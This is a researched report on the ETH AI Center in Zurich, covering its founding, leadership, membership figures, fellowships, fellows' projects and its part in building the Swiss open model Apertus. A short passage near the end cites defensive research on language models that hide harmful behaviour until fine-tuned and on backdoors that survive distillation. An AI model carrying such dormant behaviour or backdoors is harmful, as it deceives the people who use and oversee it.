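# The ETH AI Center in Zurich: founding, structure and research programs

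## What is the ETH AI Center, and who runs it?

The ETH AI Center links research on artificial intelligence (AI) across the 16 departments of ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university of science and technology. More than 30,000 people from over 120 countries study or work at the university, according to *Academic Programs Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Center. The Center opened in October 2020. Professors from every department belong to it, and a staff of at least 20 runs it day to day.

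### Why ETH Zurich wanted one body for AI

By 2020, students at the university had encountered AI for years in degree programs from mathematics to civil engineering and architecture, and researchers used it in medicine and energy. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, described this in *Healthy newborns thanks to artifical intelligence*, an article for its annual report on 2020. The Center was meant to be a common place where people who work on the basic methods could talk in person with those who apply them. Andreas Krause, the professor who chairs it, called it a central hub for AI "across all areas of research".

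ETH Zurich made its case for the centre with an example from medicine in its opening announcement, *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020). About 60 percent of newborns show symptoms of jaundice. In roughly a tenth of those, the disease becomes critical and can cause lifelong harm if untreated. Light therapy works well, but families now leave hospital sooner, so the symptoms may appear only at home. Julia Vogt, a professor of medical data science, and her colleagues worked with doctors on an app that uses just four indicators to predict the disease 48 hours before the first symptoms. The model drew on the doctors' clinical knowledge, which the data scientists could not have supplied themselves. ETH Zurich conceded that such cooperation can be a major challenge because the two sides think differently and often know little about each other's field.

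The researchers had developed the app before the Center opened, so it was not a product of the Center. The ETH Board said Vogt's projects were at the research stage and lacked the certification required for commercial use.

Two years earlier, on 8 July 2018, an outside group founded in 2016, the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology (ZHET), had written to ETH Zurich's president at the time, Lino Guzzella, and its rector, Sarah Springman. When the Center opened, ZHET (2020) presented that letter as the start of its campaign for "such a Center". But ZHET's president, Daniel Stauffacher, had told Guzzella's successor, Joël Mesot, in a message of congratulations on 9 October 2020 that the letter proposed a Chair for Ethics and Technology. A chair is a single professorship, much smaller than a university-wide center for AI research. ZHET can fairly claim to have pressed ETH Zurich early on the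 ethics of technology, but it offers no evidence that its letter led to the Center, and ETH Zurich did not mention the letter in its announcement.

ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers that aims to strengthen European AI, has local units in many cities. It established its Zurich unit on 15 September 2020, five weeks before the Center opened, and lists ETH Zurich as the participating institution. Units also hold joint events. In late 2023, eleven of them presented 152 research posters in the run-up to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. ETH Zurich said at the opening that the Center would become part of ELLIS, and the ETH Board expected it to host ELLIS members alongside visiting researchers. In 2026 the Center's head of academic programs still managed its relationship with ELLIS.

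The center opened on 20 October 2020 with a two-hour online event. In their invitation, Krause and the executive director, Alexander Ilic, promised to unite researchers of AI's "foundations, applications, and implications", meaning AI methods, their use in other fields, and their effects on people and society.

### Members, aims and premises

ETH Zurich divided the new Center's people into three groups. The core members were 29 professors from seven departments who specialised in AI itself, including machine learning, perception and natural language understanding. Associate members could come from any ETH department, other institutions or companies, and would join the core members in research projects. The Center recruited young researchers internationally as fellows and supported them with scholarships, and the core members supervised them.

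This arrangement put specialists in AI methods in the middle and people with problems to solve around them. Krause wanted the second group to do more than apply finished methods. He gave the ETH Board two examples of questions that need both groups: what a neural network must look like to solve problems in chemistry, and how to design reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so that industry can use it safely on large amounts of data.

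The Center's stated aim was AI that works reliably and gives robust, explainable and fair results. Robust results hold up when conditions change, explainable ones let a person follow how the model reached them, and fair ones do not unjustifiably disadvantage some groups of people. Krause tied these properties to the social impact and ethics of AI. ETH Zurich also argued that people accept a technology more readily when it is reliable, particularly in areas such as health, mobility and energy, and Krause called widespread acceptance "a key competitive advantage". Detlef Günther, then the university's vice president for research, said the Center was to intensify the exchange with business, politics and society. It was also to help start-ups form.

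*ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026*, an October 2025 call for applicants, still described the Center's purpose as "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems", the phrase used in the 2020 invitation. ETH Zurich attached no measure or deadline to these intentions, so they are little help in judging whether the Center has succeeded.

By the time it opened, the Center had moved into rooms in Zurich's university district. ETH Zurich announced at the opening that offices and laboratories would follow in the Andreasturm, a tower in Oerlikon, in the north of the city. By October 2025 the Center listed Oerlikon as the location of its weekly academic talks, which give people a regular chance to meet in person, as the founders intended. On Tuesdays during the semester, a professor, postdoctoral researcher or outside guest speaks for 15 to 30 minutes, and questions and conversation fill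 the rest of the hour.

### Who decides what

A chair, an executive director and a co-director lead the Center. Krause became chair when it was founded. He is a professor at ETH Zurich's Institute for Machine Learning. In machine learning, computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In *Researchers looking into AI* (2021), the ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises donations for the university, summarized his research question as how to train machines to learn and to support humans.

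Ilic, the founding executive director, came from business. He holds a doctorate from ETH Zurich and co-founded Dacuda, a start-up in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Magic Leap, an American maker of augmented reality headsets, bought Dacuda in 2017. According to a biography published by Berlin Science Week, a science festival, Ilic then led Magic Leap's Swiss branch until August 2020, two months before the Center opened. It also credits him as a co-founder of the Center. Krause praised him at the time as an entrepreneur who also knew the academic world. Pairing a professor with a company founder fits the Center's ambitions in research and start-ups.

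The ETH AI Center (2025) advertised the post of co-director in February of that year, shortly after ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, had set up the Swiss National AI Institute. According to the advertisement, the chair defines the strategy and objectives together with the executive director, with support from the co-director. The co-director oversees the core operations, which means managing the money, leading the staff and dividing budgets and people among the teams. When research engineers or project managers serve several projects at once, the co-director settles conflicts over their time. The co-director also raises funds and is the main contact for the university's foundation.

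Melanie Gabriel held the post later in 2025 and was also chief operating officer. *Top 100 Women in AI & Data* gives her both titles. In it, Greater Zurich Area, a regional marketing agency, presents a report it published jointly with the Center.

There is less evidence for 2026. In May, the ETH AI Center (2026) sought an associate to work directly with the executive director and the co-director, so both posts still existed, but it did not name the people in them. In July, Krause and Ilic were still representing the Center on the committees of the Swiss National AI Institute. The joint list *Organization* (ETH AI Center & EPFL AI Center) shows Krause as a voting member of the steering committee and Ilic as a member of the executive committee, but does not give their titles at the Center. Both men probably kept their posts. The latest confirmation for Gabriel is from 2025.

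The staff below the directors work in teams for research and operations, innovation and entrepreneurship, communications, and special projects. The academic programs unit reports to the executive director. Its head runs a grant program for computing time, negotiates exchanges with universities such as Stanford, helps professors write large funding proposals, and develops courses with them. The head also represents the unit before a faculty steering committee, through which professors other than the chair help run the Center. It is hard to judge from job advertisements how much influence this committee has relative to the chair and the directors.

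The Center advertised the posts of co-director, associate and head of academic programs as temporary. It offered the last two for one year, with the intention to extend. Professors usually stay longer than that, so continuity probably depends more on them than on the staff.

### How large the Center is

Much of the growth from 29 professors in 2020 to more than 120 in 2025 is probably due to a change in what ETH Zurich counted. The 29 were core members only, from seven departments. In its annual report for 2020, the ETH Board already reported 81 professorships from all 16 departments and expected more than 100 in future. It did not split the 81 into core and associate members, but such a large increase within months and the spread to every department suggest that the figure included both.

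The rise is slower from that wider starting point. The ETH Zurich Foundation put the number at around 102 in December 2021. ETH Zurich's call *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowship 2025* gave more than 110 in late 2024, along with five research groups from the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen. The Center reported over 120 in February 2025. An increase from 81 to 120 is about 50% in a little over four years, and more than half of it came by the end of 2021. The Center repeated "over 120" in May 2026, so the public figures show no further growth, though rounding could hide a small change.

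All of these figures are counts of affiliations, so a professor who leads a joint project or supervises a fellow would count the same as one who only comes to an occasional talk.

The Center's other figure, over 1,500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, calls for even more caution. In February 2025 the Center simply listed them beside the professors. By May 2026 it had added the word "associated", which is more accurate. Divided among 120 professors, 1,500 comes to 12 or 13 people each, about the size of a research group in a technical subject. The Center is probably counting the junior researchers in its members' groups, who belong to the departments and would be at ETH Zurich without it. The fellows, whom the Center chooses itself, are far fewer, with 17 doctoral and 8 postdoctoral researchers in December 2021.

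The Center calls itself one of the largest AI centers in Europe, which may well be true of its network of professors and their groups. The Center itself has a small staff of 20 or more, who arrange grants, courses, events and partnerships for researchers in the departments.

Private donors help fund the Center's fellowships. The ETH Zurich Foundation's magazine, *Uplift*, reported gifts from individuals and the Heidi Ras Stiftung, a foundation, in 2021, and support from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation by 2025. In *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the ETH Board announced 20 million Swiss francs in public money for 2025 to 2028. It awarded this money to the Swiss AI Initiative, a joint program of ETH Zurich and EPFL to build open AI models, not to the Center for its running costs.

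## How do the fellowships work, and what do fellows study?

Fellows of the Center win their places in a central competition, whereas professors at ETH Zurich usually hire doctoral students for their own groups. Fellows work with at least two professors from different fields and have their main desk at the Center. The ETH Zurich Foundation's *Artificial intelligence*, an appeal to donors, presents the fellowships as one of the Center's main pillars.

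The Center runs one competition for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers. According to its job advertisement *Fellowship Coordinator* (2025), it also takes part in a program of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, which ETH Zurich runs jointly with the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation.

### How the Center chooses doctoral fellows

The ETH AI Center (2020) published the rules of the doctoral competition in October 2020, the month it opened. Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science, physics, engineering, applied mathematics or another relevant field, and had to meet ETH Zurich's general requirements for a doctorate. They sent a CV, their certificates and a letter of one or two pages about the research area that interested them, but did not need a full research proposal. They also named two or three referees, whose letters were due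 by the same deadline.

The Center's professors assessed the applications four to six weeks after the deadline, and a selection committee drew up a shortlist in week six. Interviews took place between weeks eight and twelve, either online or in Zurich at the Center's expense. Applicants learned the result between weeks ten and fourteen.

At the interview, candidates gave a short talk about a past project, such as a thesis, an internship or a start-up. The interviewers then asked them about their scientific development, research ideas and career plans. Some candidates also had to solve problems or write a few lines of code.

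The committee looked mainly at scientific ability, judging each candidate's record against their opportunities and career stage. It also considered whether the candidate had skills for a particular area of application, could work in a mixed team, was interested in starting a company or otherwise putting research to use, and would contribute to life at the Center.

Successful candidates learned the name of their main supervisor. The supervisor then contacted them to find a second adviser, agree on a starting date and write a detailed research plan. Rejected candidates could apply again.

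The fellowship lasted three years. The committee could extend it by up to a year, without another interview, for a fellow who was making good progress and needed time to finish the thesis. ETH Zurich employed the fellows full-time on its standard salaries and awarded the degree, so they had to earn course credits and help with teaching. They also reported on their progress to the Center and took part in its workshops and summer schools. Fellows could also choose an industry or start-up track to gain practical experience.

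### What has changed since the first competition

In 2020, the Center planned to award 10 to 15 doctoral fellowships a year. ETH Zurich's October call for applicants, *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships 2026* (2025), offered 5 to 8. *AI Admissions Scholarships 2027 At ETH Zurich Center For Foreign Applicants* (Morgan, 2026), an article on a scholarship website, lists around 8 to 12 places for 2027, with applications open from 15 September to 27 October 2026. Morgan's account is second-hand, but the salaries in it match those in the university's 2025 call.

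The basic contract is still three years with a possible fourth. Students can now apply before finishing their master's degree, provided they complete it by June 2027 and at least three months before they start.

Applicants also have more say in whom they work with and what they work on. In the 2026 competition, they could name the professors they preferred, and they had to choose areas of interest in both AI methods and applications. ETH Zurich told them they would work on a project they had proposed.

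The list of topics has changed with the field. By the 2026 competition, it had added entries for foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks), AI agents (which carry out tasks with some independence), quantum computing and space research. Several topics from 2020 no longer had their own entries, including interpretability and explainability, fairness and bias, and the ethical, social and policy implications of AI. Interpretability and fairness may now come under a new heading, "Trustworthy AI Systems". Safety, reliability and robustness stayed on the list. Neither list was exhaustive, so students could still propose a thesis on AI ethics, but they had less encouragement to do so.

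IBM Research supported five of the topics in the 2026 competition: AI for quantum computing, basic methods for linear algebra, agents that combine data from different sources, very small models that handle both images and text, and three-dimensional models for physics simulations. Applicants could choose other topics, but a company that supports particular topics has more influence over what fellows study than a donor to a general fund.

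### Two supervisors with an equal say

In the original scheme, a core member of the Center, who specialised in AI itself, supervised the student. The second professor served as an adviser and typically came from a field where AI might be useful, such as medicine or robotics. The Center described close collaboration with this adviser as desirable.

In a later call, for postdoctoral fellows to start in 2025, the ETH AI Center promised applicants two supervising professors from different fields, with equal weight in supervision. ETH Zurich made the same promise to doctoral applicants for 2026.

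The change follows from the Center's founding idea that AI methods and their applications must develop together. A biologist who only advises can explain the data, but a computer scientist, as main supervisor, decides what counts as progress. If both have an equal say, the biologist can insist that the work answers a biological question and the computer scientist that the method is new.

The student has to satisfy both of them, though, which can be hard because a good machine learning paper may be of little interest to biologists, and a useful biological finding may involve no new method. Belonging to two groups also means two sets of meetings and habits. Two fellows described this to the ETH Zurich Foundation's magazine (Rietz, 2025, *Talent for advanced AI*). Paola Malsot, who works with Gunnar Rätsch and Valentina Boeva, said that their labs had different research cultures and that "it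 took time to adapt". Riccardo De Santi, who works across the labs of Andreas Krause, Niao He and Kjell Jorner, at first found it hard to align their cultures and "languages".

Both said they were now happy with the arrangement, and Malsot considered it an advantage. Fellows are unlikely to complain in a magazine for donors, so their remarks about the difficulties probably deserve more weight than their praise. De Santi, who had started in December 2023, was already halfway through a three-year contract when the article appeared.

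The two professors may both work on AI methods, as long as their fields differ. Daniil Dmitriev, for example, wrote his thesis with Fanny Yang, a computer scientist, and Afonso Bandeira, a mathematician. A student probably has to adjust less to a pairing like this than to one between machine learning and biology, but it also does less to connect AI with other subjects.

Dmitriev was the second doctoral fellow to graduate, in May 2025, according to the ETH AI Center's announcement on Bluesky. Alizée Pace was the first, in February 2025. The first group of fellows had to start by September 2021, so if Pace and Dmitriev were in that group, they finished in their fourth year. Doctorates in technical subjects often take that long, and two cases are too few to show whether joint supervision slows students.

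### Postdoctoral fellows

Postdoctoral fellowships last two years and normally start in September. The Center offered 5 to 8 of them for 2025 and again for 2026. Fellows propose their own project, have two supervisors and can choose the same industry or start-up track as doctoral students. The Center presents the fellowship as a step towards leading a laboratory in industry, founding a company or becoming a professor.

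For the 2025 fellowships, applicants could be up to a year away from finishing their doctoral thesis. ETH Zurich tightened this rule for 2026, requiring applicants to complete the doctorate at least three months before the fellowship began, and by June at the latest. The 2027 competition is again open to both doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, according to *ETH AI Center Fellowships 2027 in Switzerland* (Muhammad, 2026).

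### What the fellowships cost, and who pays

A postdoctoral fellow who started in 2025 was to earn 92,200 Swiss francs in the first year and 96,900 in the second, for a total of 189,100. Doctoral fellows earn 73,100 francs in the first year, 78,300 in the second and 83,500 in the third, for a total of 234,900.

| Intake | Places | Salary per fellow (CHF) | Salary for the whole intake (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
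| Postdoctoral 2025 | 5–8 | 189,100 over two years | 0.95–1.51 million |
| Postdoctoral 2026 | 5–8 | 189,700 over two years | 0.95–1.52 million |
| Doctoral 2026 | 5–8 | 234,900 over three years | 1.17–1.88 million |
| Doctoral 2027 | about 8–12 | 234,900 over three years | 1.88–2.82 million |

If the Center fills every place, the two 2026 intakes would together cost between 2.1 and 3.4 million francs, excluding the employer's social contributions, any fourth year for doctoral fellows, and expenses such as travel and computing.

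Donors pay for at least part of this. The ETH Zurich Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* still lists the Heidi Ras Stiftung, one of the early donors, but the list does not show what each gift was for, so the Stiftung may no longer support the fellowships. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, pays for Malsot and De Santi. Its managing director, Reinhold Geilsdörfer, said it supported AI researchers "to ensure a responsible digital transformation". The fellowships are a small part of its partnership with ETH Zurich, which also includes new professorships at a campus in Heilbronn, Germany.

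The ETH Zurich Foundation has not broken down the cost of the fellowships by donor, so the share that ETH Zurich pays from its own budget is unclear. Dependence on gifts could help explain why the number of doctoral places fell and then rose, though the Center has given no reason for either change.

### How many fellows there are

The latest available total is from December 2021, when the ETH Zurich Foundation counted 17 doctoral and 8 postdoctoral fellows. The 17 doctoral fellows were slightly more than the 10 to 15 the Center had planned to take each year.

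The intake sizes allow a rough estimate of the number of fellows in later years. If the Center took 5 to 8 doctoral fellows a year and each stayed three or four years, it would have 15 to 32 at a time. Five to eight postdoctoral fellows a year, each staying two years, would add 10 to 16, for a total of 25 to 48. The program may therefore have grown well beyond its 2021 size or hardly at all. Larger doctoral intakes, like the one planned for 2027, would raise the total.

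### What fellows study

The early fellows already worked on very different subjects. Jakub Macina, a doctoral fellow by 2021, combined language processing with research on learning and hoped to make education more personal and more widely accessible. Fellows have since helped build Apertus, the Swiss open language model, but most of the projects they describe are their own.

De Santi works on the methods behind generative AI, which produces new text, images or molecules. A generative model learns from existing examples and tends to recombine them. This is a drawback for a chemist looking for a new kind of catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. De Santi showed how to steer a model towards unfamiliar results by having it maximise a mathematical measure of surprise.

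In information theory, the usual measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, so rarer outcomes score higher. In base 2, an outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10. A model optimized for high scores moves away from the examples to which it assigns the highest probability.

A molecule can be highly unusual but unstable or impossible to make, so surprise alone is not enough. De Santi expected the first applications to be in making catalysts, with later ones in fields such as architecture and industrial design. In 2025 he said the work was building the "algorithmic foundations" for such tools, and Rietz did not report any catalyst or drug found with them.

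Alexander Hoyle, a postdoctoral fellow, worked with colleagues on a fault in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so researchers use embeddings to sort large collections by subject. If the texts come from several sources, however, they may be grouped by source instead. Newspaper articles about health and about taxes can end up together, while a parliamentary speech about health ends up in another group. This can mislead anyone comparing what newspapers and politicians say about a subject, because the wrong groups can look convincing. The same problem occurs with languages, even when the embeddings are meant to work across them. A remedy has to remove the traces of source or language from the numbers and keep the subject. Hoyle and his colleagues found what they called an easy fix, and EMNLP, a leading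 conference on language processing, accepted their paper in 2025.

Pace's research bears on safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, with a reward for good results. A hospital cannot let software experiment on patients, and a good treatment is hard to define with a formula. Pace combined two methods that avoid these problems. In offline learning, the software learns only from records of past decisions. In preference-based learning, people compare possible outcomes, and the software infers the goal from their choices.

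The combination is difficult because old records cover only what people did, so the software has little basis for judging other actions. Pace and Giorgia Ramponi presented the work in April 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Rätsch and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had supervised Pace's doctorate, were co-authors.

Other fellows apply AI to problems in the natural sciences. Ghjulia Sialelli, a doctoral fellow, uses machine learning and satellite data to map biomass, the total mass of living material in an area. Carbon makes up about half the dry weight of wood, so a good map of a forest's biomass also shows roughly how much carbon it stores. Measuring trees on the ground is slow. Satellites cover the whole planet but don't measure biomass directly, so the software has to learn how the satellite signal relates to biomass.

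The ETH Zurich Foundation says Sialelli's maps are detailed and interpretable and allow a more precise assessment of the world's carbon stocks, but it does not say how much more precise. Sialelli hopes to develop the maps into a long-term monitoring model that will also inform political decisions. Interpretability is useful for such decisions because governments and landowners may dispute an estimate if nobody can explain how the software produced it.

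Malsot works with spatial transcriptomics, a newer kind of data that shows which genes are active in a tissue sample and where. Researchers can use it to see how a tumour interacts with the immune cells around it. The measurements contain artefacts, patterns that come from the measuring process rather than the tissue, and Malsot is developing AI methods to find and correct them. An uncorrected artefact could look like a real difference between cells and mislead researchers who are trying to design a cancer treatment. She thinks language models have an easier task because people have already structured and cleaned the text they learn from, whereas biological data is "noisy and complex".

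## What is the Center's part in Switzerland's open AI models?

The Center and its counterpart at EPFL jointly run the national program that produced Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025. A researcher at the Center is one of the model's three leads. EPFL supplied most of the core development team, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano supplied the computer.

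### How a network of professors came to help run a national program

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023. It began with more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS, according to the initiative's website. A GPU is the chip that does most of the computation in AI training, and a GPU hour is one GPU running for an hour. Alps has 10,752 GPUs, according to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Running all year, they would provide about 94 million GPU hours, so the first allocation was roughly a tenth of the machine's yearly capacity.

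The ETH Board's grant of 20 million francs followed in 2024 and works out at 5 million a year.

According to an older page of the Swiss AI Initiative, its first phase ran until September 2024. Some groups worked on foundation models for the sciences, health, education, climate and robotics, and others worked on the underlying methods. The Center already linked AI researchers with specialists in such fields, which is probably why the universities turned to their AI centers instead of a single department.

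On 3 October 2024, ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) as a permanent home for the Initiative, according to The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024). SNAI runs the Initiative and draws on the members of both centers, which also keep their own local programs.

### Who votes and who manages

A steering committee sets the program's direction and decides who gets its resources. Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra vote on behalf of the ETH AI Center, and Martin Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut vote on behalf of EPFL's AI center. The two universities have equal voting power. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS attends as an observer.

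Ilic and Martin Rajman form the executive committee. The ETH AI Center & EPFL AI Center list both men under the ETH AI Center, which is almost certainly a mistake in Rajman's case, since the technical report and the Initiative's older page both place him at EPFL. The ETH Board had also promised that the two universities would staff the management equally. It named Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, executive director of EPFL's center, as Ilic's co-director at SNAI, but she is not on the 2026 list.

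### How researchers get computing time

The Initiative planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to *Swiss AI Initiative*, a guide for applicants from the EPFL AI Center. Projects that need more than 500,000 hours, equivalent to running 57 GPUs nonstop for a year, compete in one of two large calls held annually. Even at that minimum, the whole budget would cover only 20 to 40 such projects.

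The fourth large call opened on 3 August 2026. Applicants had to declare their interest by 24 August and submit a full proposal by 14 September. Researchers from Europe and beyond could apply, but each team needed at least one key participant from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes. Successful projects run for a year. Smaller projects can apply at any time for a six-month grant, which requires only a participant from any Swiss academic institution. All teams must aim to produce something open that others can use, such as a model, a dataset or software.

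Two of the Initiative's original research lines deal with safety. Elliott Ash of ETH Zurich and Caglar Gulcehre of EPFL led the one on human-AI alignment, the effort to make models act in line with human intentions and values. Carmela Troncoso and Florian Tramèr led the one on security, red teaming and privacy. In red teaming, researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

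The grants have supported several papers on such attacks, listed in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Publications & Preprints*. One, by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, is about harmful behavior that stays dormant until a user trains the model further. Another, by Giovanni De Muri and colleagues, is about backdoors that survive when developers use one model to train a smaller one. Both problems matter especially for open models, because anyone can download and modify them.

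### How the team built Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English. A second stage of training, which teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, covered 149 languages.

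The team used only openly available data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the requests in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web too, so they also excluded pages whose owners had objected after the copies were made. This removed about 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the non-English data, according to Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead (Lavrovsky (2026), in *Unlocking new insights in Digital Heritage*). The team also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

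The team also used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which was meant to stop the model from reproducing its training data word for word. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text, but this method leaves some tokens out of the training score. The model never learns to fill those gaps exactly, so its version of a passage soon departs from the original. In the team's tests, this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

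The Apertus team released the model's weights (its finished parameters), the training code, intermediate versions, evaluation software and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. Many companies publish only the weights. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside register, lists Apertus's training code and its weights from many stages of training as available.

### How good it was at release

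The technical report compares the larger Apertus model with many others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of these models, all after the second stage of training. OLMo 2 is fully open, like Apertus. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.3 but not its training data, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
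| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

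Among fully open models, Apertus did best on languages and regional knowledge. OLMo 2, with less than half the parameters, clearly beat it in mathematics and English general knowledge. The Llama and Qwen models beat Apertus on all seven tests, including one about Switzerland that the Apertus team had written. The team attributed part of the gap in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, which most of the other models had undergone but Apertus had not.

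The safety results were also mixed. On a test of harmful content in 12 languages, the larger model scored between 38 and 58, where lower is better. Open-weight models had averaged 21 to 45 in earlier work, though with slightly different scoring. The team found nothing in its manual tests that it thought should delay the release, but advised users to test the model extensively before deploying it.

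### Who did what

The technical report names 17 people as the core team. Eleven list only EPFL as their affiliation, three list only ETH Zurich, and three list both. Two of the three project leads, Jaggi and Bosselut, are EPFL professors. The third, Imanol Schlag, is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center.

Krause, Ilic and Klimovic were among the project's twelve advisers, half of whom came from ETH Zurich. At least one of the Center's fellows, Alexander Hoyle, worked on the second stage of training. The Center therefore contributed leadership, coordination and some of the research, while EPFL did more of the development. The Apertus website lists both AI centers as copyright holders without distinguishing their contributions.

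CSCS provided the computer, and its engineers worked with the researchers to fix problems that made early runs erratic, including slow file storage and a fault in the GPU driver. Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at once. Eventually, each GPU ran about 80 percent as efficiently in the full group of 4,096 as in a group of 32. The team estimates that it could now repeat the training in about 90 days, using 5 gigawatt hours of electricity for the computation.

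### Version 1.5 and the plans for version 2

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. CSCS (2026) described it as an improvement on the first release, not a new model. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller model on another 4 trillion.

Apertus can now take in images and sound but still answers only in text. It can handle 262,144 tokens at a time, four times as many as before. It also has a thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, but users cannot combine this with tools such as a search engine, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's model description, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. A separate set of 16 small models, Apertus Mini, is for devices with little memory or computing power.

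Other open-weight models rated the model's answers against the Apertus Charter, a statement of how the team thinks AI should behave. The team used these ratings instead of direct human feedback to shape the model's behavior. This is cheap, but any blind spots the rating models share can carry over to Apertus.

Real users may now help correct that. In September 2026, the Swiss technology company Proton added Apertus 1.5 as an option in Lumo, its AI assistant, which has tens of millions of users. Conversations stay encrypted, but users can choose to send the researchers anonymised feedback on an answer. Schlag called this "a game changer" for a publicly developed model (Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). How much it helps will depend on how many people choose Apertus and send feedback.

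Lavrovsky's roadmap lists version 2.0 for the first quarter of 2027 and version 2.5 for the third. In an interview with ti&m, a Swiss IT company, the project described two releases a year, one an update and the other a completely new model. The dates may slip a little. In May 2026, Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI center, still expected version 1.5 in June (Salathé (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*).

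### Is a public model worth having?

Nobody involved claims that Apertus matches the best commercial models. Salathé considers it the best fully open academic model in the world but "kein Vergleich" (no comparison) to commercial ones, because of limited resources and legal constraints. An outside test soon after the release, heise online's *Apertus tested*, also found that it could not compete with the leading models.

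One benefit of an open model is control over data. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate government documents, including personal papers at its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. Openness also helps research. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model. A third benefit is training people. According to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies. Lavrovsky puts the number involved in Apertus at more than 100.

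By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Someone who downloads a model may never use it, so Lavrovsky's count of at least 70 outside deployments is a better measure of use.

Companies that have tried the model are divided. Artificialy, the Ticino firm behind the canton's translation service, often prefers it for Switzerland's national languages but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. One of the firm's managers estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Artificialy's criticism is more convincing because the firm earns money with Apertus. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found version 1.5 more useful than its predecessor but still too inclined to give answers that its sources did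 not support. Liip had not used Apertus for any client.

Training the models also takes computing time that other researchers could use. The main training run alone used more than half as many GPU hours as the Initiative had initially received. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how to share the computing time.

### Can Switzerland be independent in AI?

Apertus runs on American technology. Alps uses Nvidia chips, and SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to buy them before the US government restricted exports. Full independence would require control of every step from chips to data. Salathé, who helps to run one of the two centers behind the program, told Swissinfo that this was "completely impossible" for a small country (*Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*).

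The Federal Chancellery, which supports the Swiss government, doubts that the country can sustain such technology in the long run. It told Swissinfo that volunteers around the world maintain open-source models, and that Apertus therefore offers no extra stability. Volunteers do maintain many open-source projects, but this description fits Apertus poorly. Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and partner of the Initiative, said at the launch that engineers and researchers from CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL would update the model. The Chancellery's doubt about long-term funding is harder to answer, because the current grant ends in 2028.

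Swissinfo put Swiss spending at around 100 million francs for Alps and 20 million for the Initiative, plus about 10 million a year for management and energy. Singapore has set aside the equivalent of 1.3 billion francs for AI projects.

Ilic wants Switzerland to spend more on computing power. He told Swissinfo in late 2025, for the same article, that the country will probably need 20 to 100 times more of it within ten years. This estimate is often cited, but the article gives no calculation for it. It would require growth of 35 to 58 percent a year. With today's chips, it would mean replacing the 10,752 GPUs in Alps with between 215,000 and 1.1 million, although newer chips will each do more work. Ilic helps run a program that would benefit from the spending, and a range this wide is more useful for arguing for investment than for planning a particular machine.

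Sharing the cost with other countries would be more realistic. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London have proposed a federation of national AI systems that share data, infrastructure and research. Switzerland's open approach suits this idea, since other countries can already build on Apertus without asking permission. An agreement in January 2026 also made Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI a partner in the Swiss effort. The partnership can bring in ideas and people, but Switzerland would still have to buy its chips abroad.

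## How does the Center work with companies, and where do its graduates go?

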